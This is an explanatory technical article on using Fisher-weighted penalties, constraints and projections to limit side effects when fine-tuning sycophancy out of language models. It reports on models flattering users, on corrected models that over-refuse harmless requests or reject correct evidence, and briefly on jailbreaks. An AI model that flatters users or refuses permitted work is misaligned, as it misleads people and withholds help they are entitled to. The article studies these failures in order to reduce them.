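# Fisher-weighted constraints for limiting side effects when correcting unsafe model heuristics

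## What is collateral damage when a model's bad habit is corrected?

In work on language models, collateral damage is any unwanted change in behaviour that a correction causes outside its target. For example, a chatbot trained to stop flattering its users may start arguing with them when they are right, or follow formatting instructions less carefully. Fisher-weighted constraints are one family of methods for limiting this damage. During the correction, they penalize changes to the parts of the model on which its other behaviour depends. The idea comes from continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network can learn new things without losing old ones.

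### How training changes a model

A language model has adjustable numbers called weights. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by choosing one token after another. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text in the training examples. The gradient of the loss lists its slope for each weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

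Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a finished model with a much smaller set of examples. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the company scores them using a set of reward signals, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

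Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so many researchers train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They freeze each original weight matrix W and learn an addition to it, BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 16 has only 131,072. Even such a small addition can do a lot of harm, and the worst damage described below came from adapters of rank 16.

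### The running example

An unsafe heuristic is a simple rule a model has learned that often works but produces harmful behaviour when it fails. One example is "Agree with whatever the user claims", which often works because much of what users claim is true. Researchers call this habit sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as a tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. Sycophancy can do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) described users' reports that the chatbot had seemed to cheer on people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

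Developers can't always remove the cause of a bad habit from the training data, because sometimes nobody can find it. OpenAI suspected a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other causes. But *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a case where sycophancy rose sharply during one stage of training the open model OLMo 3, although no sycophantic signal was apparent in the data. Filtering out 30,000 suspect training pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly, and a developer in that position has to correct the finished model.

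Suppose a model agrees with users' mistaken claims, and a developer fine-tunes it on a correction set of a few hundred examples of polite disagreement. In one example, a user writes, "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney. Am I right?", and the target response is a polite correction that the capital is Canberra.

Three groups of inputs matter here, and Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, test edits to language models against all of them:

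- Target inputs, on which behaviour should change: the false claims in the correction set.
- Related inputs, to which the fix should extend: the same claims in other words, false claims on other subjects, a user who objects after the model has answered correctly.
- Inputs to leave alone: everything else, from arithmetic and code to requests that the model already refuses for good reason.

Locality is the degree to which behaviour on the inputs to leave alone stays as it was.

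When correcting sycophancy, some inputs on which the model's behavior should not change look almost exactly like the inputs being corrected. For example, changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" in a user's question about Australia's capital changes the right response from disagreement to agreement. If every example in the correction set contains a false claim, "check the claim" and "disagree with anyone who offers an opinion" fit the set equally well, so fine-tuning may not teach the model the first rule. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to pair each wrong-opinion prompt with a right-opinion prompt on the same question so that the model doesn't learn to always disagree.

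Disputing true claims is the most obvious damage in the example, but correction can also affect behaviour less related to the bad habit. The corrected model may write five sentences when asked for a summary in exactly three. It may also lose a safety behaviour, such as declining dangerous requests, because the correction set contains no refusals and nothing in training rewarded refusing. Ikram and colleagues list brittle reasoning, weaker instruction-following and broken fluency among the ways that seemingly successful edits can degrade a model.

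### Why the damage spreads

The same weights serve many behaviours, so correcting one can change others. If g_c is the gradient of the loss on the correction set and g_p is the gradient of the loss on a behaviour worth preserving, a training step of size η moves the weights by −η g_c and, to first order, changes the preserved loss by −η (g_c · g_p). The correction improves the other behaviour when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions and worsens it when they oppose each other. For behaviour the model has already learned well, g_p is close to zero, and the effect depends on the curvature, which is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't measure the effect on the preserved behaviour, so it provides no way to distinguish harmless steps from harmful ones.

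Severe collateral damage is called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it is trained on something new. The damage depends partly on which parts of the model are changed. Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues confined a repair for toxic output to the parts of a model most responsible for that output. On the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, their method disrupted general performance 46% less than the closest competing method, according to their laboratory's summary, *Can you fix a large language model without breaking everything else* (2025).

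To protect other behaviour deliberately, a developer needs examples of it. These examples form the preservation set, which some papers call the retain set or capability set. The set is always a sample, because nobody can list everything a language model does. Developers hope that whatever protects the sampled behaviour will also protect similar behaviour.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers usually measure collateral damage by running benchmarks before and after the correction. Ikram and colleagues use five: MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects), GSM8K (school math problems), IFEval (instruction-following tasks that a program can check), ARC-C (science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

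A corrected model can lose 50 answers it used to get right, gain 50 others, and keep the same average score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore compares answers item by item, counts right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately, and subtracts the number expected from lucky guessing. Guessing can cause enough changes to matter. On four-option questions, with 70% accuracy both before and after, the paper's formula attributes about 3 losses per 100 items to chance.

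Counting flips cannot detect side effects in behaviour that the benchmark doesn't test. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, identified 1,000 weights that support sycophancy in each of two open models and set them to zero. They used a preservation set of neutral factual questions and general instructions to avoid weights that other behaviour needs. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and new phrasings, and scores for reading, factual recall and coding stayed close to the original, so the correction was clean by the usual standard. But the models also became less willing to accept information from experts, reference works and tools, even when it would have corrected a mistake. Neither the preservation set nor the standard benchmarks included examples of this behaviour.

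A second way of measuring damage compares the two models' probabilities directly. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the corrected model's distribution p and the original's q, it is the sum over possible outputs of p × ln(p/q). Suppose a user makes a true claim and the model can only agree or dispute. The original model agrees with probability 0.9 and disputes with probability 0.1. After the correction the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. Then

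KL = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31.

Identical distributions give zero. The order matters: swapping p and q in this example gives 0.23. Small shifts cost very little, and the cost grows with the square of the shift, roughly. Moving the probability of agreement from 0.9 to 0.89 gives a divergence of about 0.0005, and moving it to 0.88 gives about 0.0021, four times as much for twice the change. (The Fisher matrix, which the next section introduces, describes this square law for small changes in the weights.)

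For a real model, researchers compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token and average it over held-out prompts, which were not used in training. This detects changes too small to alter an answer, which would not affect a benchmark score. But the divergence does not show whether a change is good or bad. It would still be 0.31 if the user's claim had been false, and in that case the developer would want the model to shift towards disputing it. Averaging also dilutes rare damage. If one prompt in a thousand shifts by 0.31 and the others don't change, the mean is 0.0003.

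A third measure, common after safety training, is the number of needless refusals. The tester sends requests that look harmful but aren't, and counts how many the model declines. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, after training Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. One of their methods cut the success rate of attacks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered substantially fewer of the harmless requests. They point out that these tests measure only whether the model refused, not the quality of its answer. A model would therefore pass even if it told a user that Canberra is not the capital of Australia.

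Their separate sycophancy experiments have a similar gap. They measured sycophancy on MMLU questions with a user's wrong suggestion added, and ability on the same questions with no suggestion. One of their methods did well on both tests. Neither test includes a user who suggests the right answer, which is where over-correction would appear.

### A case of over-correction

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, looked for collateral damage from suppressing sycophancy. They gave four open models questions from four datasets and followed each answer with one of two kinds of message. When the model was right, the user pushed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When the model was wrong, it received real evidence for the right answer, either as a reference note or as the user's own statement. They measured how often the model abandoned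 a correct answer under pressure alone and how often it corrected a wrong one when given evidence. A good correction lowers the first rate without changing the second.

They then trained rank-16 adapters on pairs of preferred and rejected responses that taught the model to keep a correct answer when the user pushed back. They used 336 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the changes on held-out questions, in percentage points.

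| Dataset | Giving in to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's evidence | Accuracy with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 | +5.0 |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known entities) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 | +7.8 |
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 | −5.7 |

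The first column shows that the correction reduced sycophancy on all four datasets. On EX-FEVER, though, the model's responsiveness to evidence fell more than its sycophancy did, and it also became less accurate when nobody challenged it. The rule "keep your first answer" would fit the training pairs perfectly and would produce a similar pattern on true-or-false questions. That rule can't fully explain the results, because the same model became better at using evidence on PopQA.

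Across all four models, the training reduced giving in to pressure in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, at least one of the two updating rates got worse. Some of these drops are small (one is 1.2 points), so the size of the largest losses is more informative than the count. The other four combinations all involve Qwen3-8B, which gave in more often after training than before.

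*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the running example. It used 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. The user then offered the correct answer, adding "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on synthetic examples of disagreement with false claims accepted the correct answer 35.2% (LLaMA2), 27.4% (Mistral) and 46.7% (Qwen) of the time. Models that were only told to think step by step accepted it 75.2%, 60.9% and 73.3% of the time. The comparison is imperfect, because step-by-step prompting can itself make a model more agreeable and the paper gives no figures for the untouched models. Even so, the fine-tuned models turned down most of the correct answers users offered, which is a new bad habit.

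This may keep happening because giving in to a user and learning from one seem to depend, in good part, on the same weights and neurons. When Shapira and colleagues repeated their search for weights using only claims from reliable sources, with no sycophancy in the examples, about a third of the 1,000 weights they found had also turned up in the original search. Ma and colleagues compared the 50 neurons most involved in yielding to pressure with the 50 most involved in updating on evidence. On TruthfulQA, the two sets shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model.

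Ma and colleagues also tried adding examples of proper updating to the training data. This nearly removed the problem for Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, where updating on a reference note rose by 0.9 points instead of falling by 53.7, and giving in to pressure still fell by 26.4 points. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset, updating on a reference note still fell by 24.3 points. This approach also requires knowing beforehand which behaviour is at risk.

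The alternative is to constrain the weights themselves, by computing once which directions of weight change the model's existing behaviour is sensitive to and penalising movement along them during training. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, does this with the Fisher matrix. Can such a constraint let a model learn to dispute false claims without also learning to dispute true ones, when the two behaviours share so many weights?

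## How does a Fisher-weighted penalty hold other behaviour in place?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the correction loss for moving each weight. The penalty grows with the square of the movement and is scaled by that weight's own multiplier from the Fisher matrix. Weights with large multipliers barely move during the correction, so it mostly changes weights with small ones. The penalty can be derived from KL divergence, using only the original model and a preservation set, or from Bayes' rule, as in the original derivation.

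### What the Fisher matrix contains

Take a text x from the preservation set and a possible next token y. The original model, with weights θ₀, gives y some probability. If a single weight θᵢ rises slightly, the logarithm of that probability changes at a rate sᵢ, which ordinary training software can compute for all the weights at once. The Fisher matrix F has one row and one column for each weight, and its entries are averages of products of these rates:

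Fᵢⱼ = average of sᵢsⱼ.

The diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ is the average of sᵢ² over texts in the preservation set and over possible next tokens, with each token counted in proportion to the probability the original model gives it. The calculation doesn't use correct answers. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) explains that Fᵢᵢ is a sensible measure of importance because it reflects how much the network's output would change if weight i changed slightly.

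In the earlier example, a model can only agree with a true claim or dispute it, and it agrees with probability p = 0.9. Suppose the model has a single weight, the log-odds of agreeing, ln(p/(1−p)). Raising the weight increases the log-probability of agreeing at a rate of 0.1 and lowers the log-probability of disputing at a rate of 0.9, so F = 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

### Why the KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ

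Let Δ be the change in the weights and D(Δ) the KL divergence between the original model and the changed one, averaged over the preservation set:

D(Δ) = average over x of Σ p₀(y|x) [log p₀(y|x) − log p_Δ(y|x)],

where the sum runs over tokens y, p₀ is the original model and p_Δ the changed one. For a small Δ, a Taylor expansion approximates D by its value at Δ = 0, plus a term for its slope there, plus a term for its curvature.

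1. The value is zero, because the two models are identical when Δ = 0.
2. The slope is also zero. It equals minus the average of the rates sᵢ under the model's own probabilities. Multiplying each token's rate by its probability gives the rate at which the probability itself changes, and these changes must cancel, since the probabilities always add up to 1.
3. The curvature is minus the average second derivative of log p. By the rules of calculus, that second derivative is (second derivative of p)/p − sᵢsⱼ. The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before: the probabilities keep adding up to 1. What remains is the average of sᵢsⱼ, which is F.

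Hence

D(Δ) ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ.

In the one-weight model, lowering the log-odds by 0.1 takes the probability of agreeing from 0.9 to about 0.891. The formula gives ½ × 0.09 × 0.1² = 0.00045, and the exact divergence is 0.00046. Swapping the two models inside the divergence makes no difference at this order of accuracy, although it does for large changes. (Real corrections can be large enough to strain the formula, which is the subject of the next section.)

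This derivation holds even if the original model is poorly trained, because a model's divergence from itself is always zero, which is the minimum. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for any smooth measure of the gap between two models' outputs that is never negative and is zero when the outputs match. At the original weights, the measure's curvature exactly equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is F for KL divergence.

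### The Bayesian derivation

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2017) derives the penalty in a different way. It considers a network that learns task A and then task B without further access to the data for A. In a correction, A is everything the model already does and B is the correction set.

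Bayes' rule says how plausible each setting of the weights is once both sets of data are in:

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. The second is the old posterior, the plausibility of each setting given the old data alone. It contains all the information the old data can contribute, so a developer who had it could throw the data away. Nobody can compute it for a real network, so EWC replaces it with something simpler in three steps.

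1. The Laplace approximation replaces the log posterior with a quadratic around its peak, which turns the posterior into a Gaussian. The peak is θ₀, where training on A ended. A peak has no slope, so only the curvature matters.
2. The Fisher matrix, times the number of old examples N_A, stands in for that curvature. In his own account of the derivation, Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, states the assumption behind this step, which is that the network predicts the old data almost perfectly.
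3. The diagonal approximation sets every entry of F off the diagonal to zero. For a model with eight billion weights the full matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, while the diagonal has eight billion.

The loss to minimise is then

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)².

Apart from λ, the second term is the diagonal version of ½ΔᵀFΔ, so the two derivations give the same formula. But their assumptions differ in a way that matters for corrections. The Bayesian derivation assumes that all the old data is evidence worth keeping, including whatever taught the model to agree with mistaken users. With the KL derivation, the developer chooses which behaviour to preserve and can keep mistaken claims out of the preservation set.

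The third step also causes a problem for behaviours that share weights. Suppose an output depends only on the sum θ₁ + θ₂. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the full matrix gives this move zero penalty. The diagonal omits the interaction between the two weights, so it penalises the move as if both changes did harm. A full Fisher matrix can therefore let one behaviour change while protecting another that uses exactly the same weights, whereas a diagonal one would hold both in place.

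*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) gives a third derivation, for the empirical Fisher, a version of F that is common in work on EWC. The empirical Fisher takes the rates only at the token that follows in the data. To first order, a change Δ alters the loss on old example n by gₙ · Δ, where gₙ is the gradient of that example's loss. The average of (gₙ · Δ)² over the old examples is exactly ΔᵀFΔ with the empirical F. So the penalty discourages changes in the loss on each old example, whether the loss rises or falls.

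Wiest also points out a flaw in the penalty that this derivation exposes: an example that the model fits well has a small gradient and adds almost nothing to F, yet later training can still destroy the behaviour. In the agree-or-dispute model, an example contributes a squared rate of 0.25 when its recorded answer has probability 0.5, but only 0.000001 when that probability is 0.999. A behaviour the model performs almost perfectly, such as refusing a plainly dangerous request, could therefore get very little protection.

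### A correction with two weights

Suppose a correction has the loss ½[(θ₁−1)² + (θ₂−1)²] and training starts at (0, 0). The correction would like both weights to reach 1. Much of the model's other behaviour depends on θ₁, whose Fisher entry is 100, and little depends on θ₂, whose entry is 0.01. With the Fisher-weighted penalty, training minimises

½[(θ₁−1)² + (θ₂−1)²] + (λ/2)[100θ₁² + 0.01θ₂²].

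Setting the slope to zero for each weight gives θᵢ = 1/(1 + λFᵢᵢ). The table compares the result for λ = 1 with the results for no penalty and for a uniform penalty. The uniform penalty applies the same multiplier to both weights, chosen to give the same KL as the Fisher-weighted penalty.

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Correction loss | Estimated KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
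| Fisher-weighted penalty, λ = 1 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 0.490 | 0.0098 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.972 | 0.0098 |

An estimated KL of 50 is far too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate, and indicates only that the damage would be severe. For the same estimated disturbance to other behaviour, the Fisher-weighted penalty allows training to remove about half of the correction loss, compared with less than 3% under the uniform penalty. The uniform penalty has to be strong enough to hold θ₁ in place, and at that strength it also holds θ₂ in place.

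Half of the loss remains because half of the correction depended on θ₁. If the whole correction had depended on θ₁, the loss would have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.490. A Fisher-weighted penalty can't change one behaviour while preserving another if the only way to change the first is to move the weights in directions the second depends on. It helps when the correction can be made in other directions, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected this to be possible in most large networks. They argued that many different settings of the weights give the same performance, so some good solution to the new task probably lies close to the old weights.

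They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for important weights. At the first training step no weight has moved, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. After that, the penalty pulls each weight back with a force of λFᵢᵢ times its distance from its old value, and the weight settles where this pull balances the gradient of the correction loss. In the example, with plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.01, θ₁ practically reaches its resting point in one step, while θ₂ needs about 450 steps to get within 1% of its resting point. With a step size of 0.1, θ₁ would overshoot further each time and training would diverge. Strong penalties on sensitive weights therefore force small steps on all weights, unless the optimiser adapts its step size to each weight.

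### The first experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on networks that are very small by current standards. Their first test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each task used its own random shuffle of the pixels, applied identically to every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units learned three such tasks in order, making 20 passes through the data for each and never returning to earlier data.

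Ordinary gradient descent forgot task A soon after training on B began. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn B properly, much as in the two-weight example. EWC learned the new tasks and kept its performance on the old ones. Its error rate grew only modestly over longer sequences, whereas earlier methods had given reasonable results on at most two shuffles. The comparison was fairly generous to the rival method, dropout (which switches off random units during training). Dropout's settings were chosen from 50 random combinations, and the network was reset to its best earlier weights whenever the average error kept rising.

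"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also measures how far two tasks relied on the same weights, by scaling their Fisher matrices to the same total and computing an overlap between 0 and 1. When the tasks differed only by shuffled pixels in an 8 × 8 square in the middle of the image, they overlapped heavily throughout the network. When the shuffled square was 26 × 26, nearly the whole image, the overlap fell in the early layers, but the layers near the output still served both tasks. This is discouraging for developers, because sycophancy and proper updating on evidence are much more like the first pair of tasks than the second.

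In the second, harder test, a single network learned ten Atari games, which came up in random order and could repeat. The researchers scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. They averaged the results over ten sets of games drawn from a pool of 19, with four runs of each set. With plain gradient descent, the total stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several, though it didn't match ten separate networks trained on one game each.

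This test combined EWC with a module that recognised which game was being played, a few parameters specific to each game, and a network about four times the usual size. The penalty applied to a game only after 20 million frames of play, with its Fisher entries estimated from 100 small batches of stored experience and λ set to 400 by trial. The result shows that the penalty can determine whether such a system forgets or remembers, but not how effective it would be alone.

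In a last experiment, the researchers tested the Fisher entries themselves by training a network on one game and adding random noise to its weights. Noise in proportion to the inverse of F, which fell mostly on weights with small Fisher entries, hurt the score less than noise spread evenly, so the entries did carry information about importance. But noise confined to directions in which F predicted no effect at all hurt the score just as much as the inverse-F noise. The researchers concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. A correction under EWC mainly changes those weights, so this error leads directly to unintended changes in other behaviour.

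### A series of corrections

Developers usually need to correct a model more than once, and each correction should preserve the earlier ones. For example, a correction for needless refusals should not undo an earlier one for sycophancy. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to both earlier solutions by adding two penalties, one centred on the weights after the first task and the other on the weights after the second.

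Huszár objected that this counts task A twice. The penalty for A already applied while the network learned B, so the weights after B reflect both tasks. Applying the Laplace approximation consistently gives a single penalty centred on the latest weights, in which each weight's multiplier is the sum of its Fisher entries from all earlier tasks.

Suppose a weight θ starts at 0, with a Fisher entry of 1 and λ = 1. If the first correction has the loss ½(θ−1)², the penalised solution is θ = 0.5. Now suppose the next correction doesn't depend on this weight. Huszár's penalty, ½ × 2 × (θ−0.5)², leaves the weight at 0.5. The sum of the two separate penalties, ½θ² and ½(θ−0.5)², is lowest at 0.25, so using them would undo half of the first correction.

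The EWC team replied in the same journal in 2018. They accepted that the two forms differ once there are more than two tasks, but defended their own because it worked in experiments. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Huszár had already noted that tuning λ for each task can give later tasks more weight and so hide the bias. Someone making a series of corrections may not be able to do that much tuning. Huszár's version also needs less memory, since it stores one set of weights and one running sum however many corrections there are. Van de Ven uses it in his comparison of Fisher estimates.

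Moving the centre to the latest weights has a drawback for safety work, though, because the penalty then limits each correction's distance from the previous model and not from the original. Estimated KL grows with the square of the distance, so ten equal changes in the same direction, each with a KL of 0.01, together give a KL of about 1 from the original. A developer who wants to bound the total change also has to keep the original weights and measure from them.

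### Penalty, constraint and projection

The same matrix can restrict a correction in three ways. EWC uses it in a penalty that adds to the loss when preserved behaviour changes. If the correction loss is steep enough, training will still change that behaviour.

A constraint sets a limit instead. The developer chooses a tolerance ε for the KL divergence and minimises the correction loss subject to

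ΔᵀFΔ ≤ 2ε.

The factor of 2 cancels the ½ in the quadratic formula. In the two-weight example, a constraint with ε = 0.0098 gives the same answer as a penalty with λ = 1. For simple bowl-shaped losses like this one, every binding constraint has a penalty strength that gives the same result.

Nobody knows before training which strength that is. λ sets how much the correction loss must fall to justify one more unit of KL. The resulting KL also depends on how steep the correction loss is and how much of the correction can go through insensitive weights. In the example, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the estimated KL from 0.42 to 0.0098, a factor of 43. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the KL only to 0.0042, because θ₁ already barely moves and nearly all of the remaining KL comes from θ₂.

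If a program sums the loss over ten examples instead of averaging it, the correction loss is ten times as steep, so λ = 1 has the effect of λ = 0.1. The estimated KL is then 0.42, when the developer may have expected 0.0098. If the correction needs the weights to reach 2 instead of 1, the KL at λ = 1 is four times as large.

The Bayesian derivation suggests a value for λ, because the number of old examples, N_A, appears in its place. If the correction loss averages over N_B examples, λ = N_A/N_B, or about 300 for 100,000 old examples and 336 correction pairs. This ratio reflects how much evidence there is on each side, but it doesn't determine the resulting KL. Huszár explains that EWC replaced the count with an adjustable number because the Laplace approximation tends to be overconfident when data are finite. The scale of F also varies between implementations. On a split version of MNIST,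 van de Ven found that one common shortcut for estimating F needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did, and he warns researchers against copying λ from other papers.

With a penalty, according to Xiao and colleagues, the drift is known only after training. A developer with a fixed limit on drift has to either train, measure the KL, adjust λ and train again, or adjust λ during training whenever the estimated KL moves above or below the limit.

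Low-curvature projection removes the part of an update that lies along high-curvature directions and keeps the rest. These directions are the eigenvectors of F, which are perpendicular to each other and each have their own curvature. If an update moves a distance aₖ along each eigenvector k, with curvature cₖ, the estimated KL is ½ Σ cₖaₖ². For an update of a given length, this estimate is small when the update moves only along directions where cₖ is small. CrispEdit and CurvDelta are both projection methods of this kind for language models.

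In the two-weight example, projection would freeze θ₁ and let θ₂ move to 1. The correction loss would be 0.5 and the estimated KL 0.005, close to what the penalty achieved, with no λ to tune. However, projection needs a cut-off between high and low curvature, and it doesn't protect directions just below the cut-off. It also doesn't limit how far the weights move. If the correction required θ₂ = 10, the projected update would move θ₂ there and the estimated KL would be 0.5, a hundred times larger.

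Xiao and colleagues account for this in their bound. For each layer, the estimated KL is at most half the highest remaining curvature times the squared length of the update. The cut-off fixes the curvature in advance, but the length depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. A developer who uses projection must therefore also limit the length of the update to guarantee ΔᵀFΔ ≤ 2ε.

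## Does the constraint guarantee a limit on the damage?

The constraint does not guarantee a limit on the damage by itself. Keeping ΔᵀFΔ below 2ε limits an estimate of the KL divergence, and the estimate is reliable only for small changes to the weights. In one test on a language model, described below, the measured divergence was between 2,400 and a million times larger than the computed limit. Even an accurate limit on the average divergence allows severe damage on a few prompts or over a long answer.

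### From weights to behaviour

Suppose a developer sets ε = 0.02 and training satisfies the constraint. To conclude anything about a particular behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, the developer has to infer the true KL from the estimated KL, the KL on that prompt from the average over prompts, and the change in the behaviour's probability from the KL on that prompt.

The estimate is close to the true KL only when the update is small. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) gives the matching formula for the rise in an old task's loss as ½ΔᵀFΔ + O(‖Δ‖³). The remainder term shrinks with the cube of the update's length, so it has little effect if the update is short enough. But the Fisher matrix does not determine how short the update must be, because the remainder depends on how the curvature changes as the weights move.

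Getting from the average to a single prompt requires assuming that the change is spread evenly over prompts, which is often false.

Only the last step, from KL to probability, needs no assumption about the model. Pinsker's inequality, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use for language models, limits the change in the probability of any output, or any set of outputs, to

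√(KL/2), or 1 if that is smaller.

A KL of 0.02 therefore allows a change of at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. In the earlier example, where the probability of agreeing with a true claim fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the KL from the original model is 0.23. Pinsker's inequality allows a change of up to 0.34, and the actual change was 0.3. Once the KL reaches 2, the inequality no longer limits the change.

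### Published bounds on forgetting

Several papers bound forgetting using curvature and the size of the update. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) bounds it by half the highest curvature of the old task's loss times the squared length of the update. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that this bound is vacuous if the weights move so far that the second-order approximation fails.

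Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, proves a version for updates confined to a chosen set of directions, as in low-curvature projection. There is a ρ > 0 such that, for any linear subspace S,

F_max(S, ρ) ≤ (λ(S)/2)ρ² + O(ρ³).

Here F_max(S, ρ) is the largest rise in the old loss that any update in S of length ρ or less can cause, and λ(S) is the highest curvature of that loss along any direction in S. The result supports the idea behind projection, since removing high-curvature directions lowers λ(S). But it shows only that a suitable ρ exists, without giving a value for ρ or for the constant hidden in O(ρ³), so a developer can't check whether a given correction is small enough.

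Conversely, Cosentino proves that if S allows any first-order change in the outputs on old inputs, some update in S raises the old loss by an amount that grows with the square of that change. The proof assumes a link between the loss's curvature and changes in the output. An approximate projection can therefore reduce the damage but can't rule it out for every update it permits.

More detailed measurements near the original weights wouldn't solve the problem in general. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, prove that two smooth systems can match exactly within a region, including in any number of derivatives, and still differ by any chosen amount in the probability of an event that depends on what happens outside that region. A model could have the Fisher matrix the developer computed and still behave quite differently after a large update.

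That theorem is about systems constructed to prove it, and real models might be less prone to the problem, but Su and Zhang's experiments suggest that they have it too. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on new facts and tracked how strongly each model retained old ones. Their local model predicted the effect of small changes to the weights with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it failed on new data. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than the largest change for which they had validated the local model.

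One bound limits the probability that a run makes the model forget a given fact, and it includes a term for how much the model's sensitivities change during training. It held in all 112 experimental conditions, but covered only facts whose sensitivities changed by less than their margin of safety. When the term was left out, the bound failed in 14 of the conditions. These results come from plain gradient descent, mostly over 40 steps. Under Adam, the kind of optimiser most people use for fine-tuning, the effects of small pushes stopped scaling in proportion after about ten steps. A penalty or projection that uses one Fisher matrix, computed before training, has no term for changes in sensitivity.

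### Why confident answers are a problem

The quadratic formula can fail badly even for a model with a single weight. Suppose the model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.999 and otherwise complies, and the weight is again the log-odds, this time of refusing. The Fisher entry is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. To bring the probability of refusal down to 0.5, the log-odds must fall from 6.91 to 0. The estimated KL is

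½ × 0.000999 × 6.91² ≈ 0.024,

while the true KL is

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.5) ≈ 0.685,

about 29 times as large. The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes and compares the actual change in the refusal rate with the most that Pinsker's inequality would allow if the estimated KL were correct.

| Probability of refusal afterwards | Estimated KL | True KL | Largest change allowed by the estimate | Actual change |
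|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0027 | 0.0067 | 3.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 7.4 points | 9.9 points |
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.685 | 10.9 points | 49.9 points |
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 2.29 | 14.4 points | 89.9 points |

The estimate is wrong because the formula uses the starting curvature throughout, but the curvature changes along the way. For a two-way choice, the curvature is p(1−p), which is 0.001 at the start and 0.25 when the two options are equally likely, 250 times higher. The formula therefore underestimates the KL of making a confident model uncertain. It overestimates the KL of making an uncertain model confident. For example, moving from 0.5 to 0.999 has an estimated KL of 5.96 and a true KL of 2.76.

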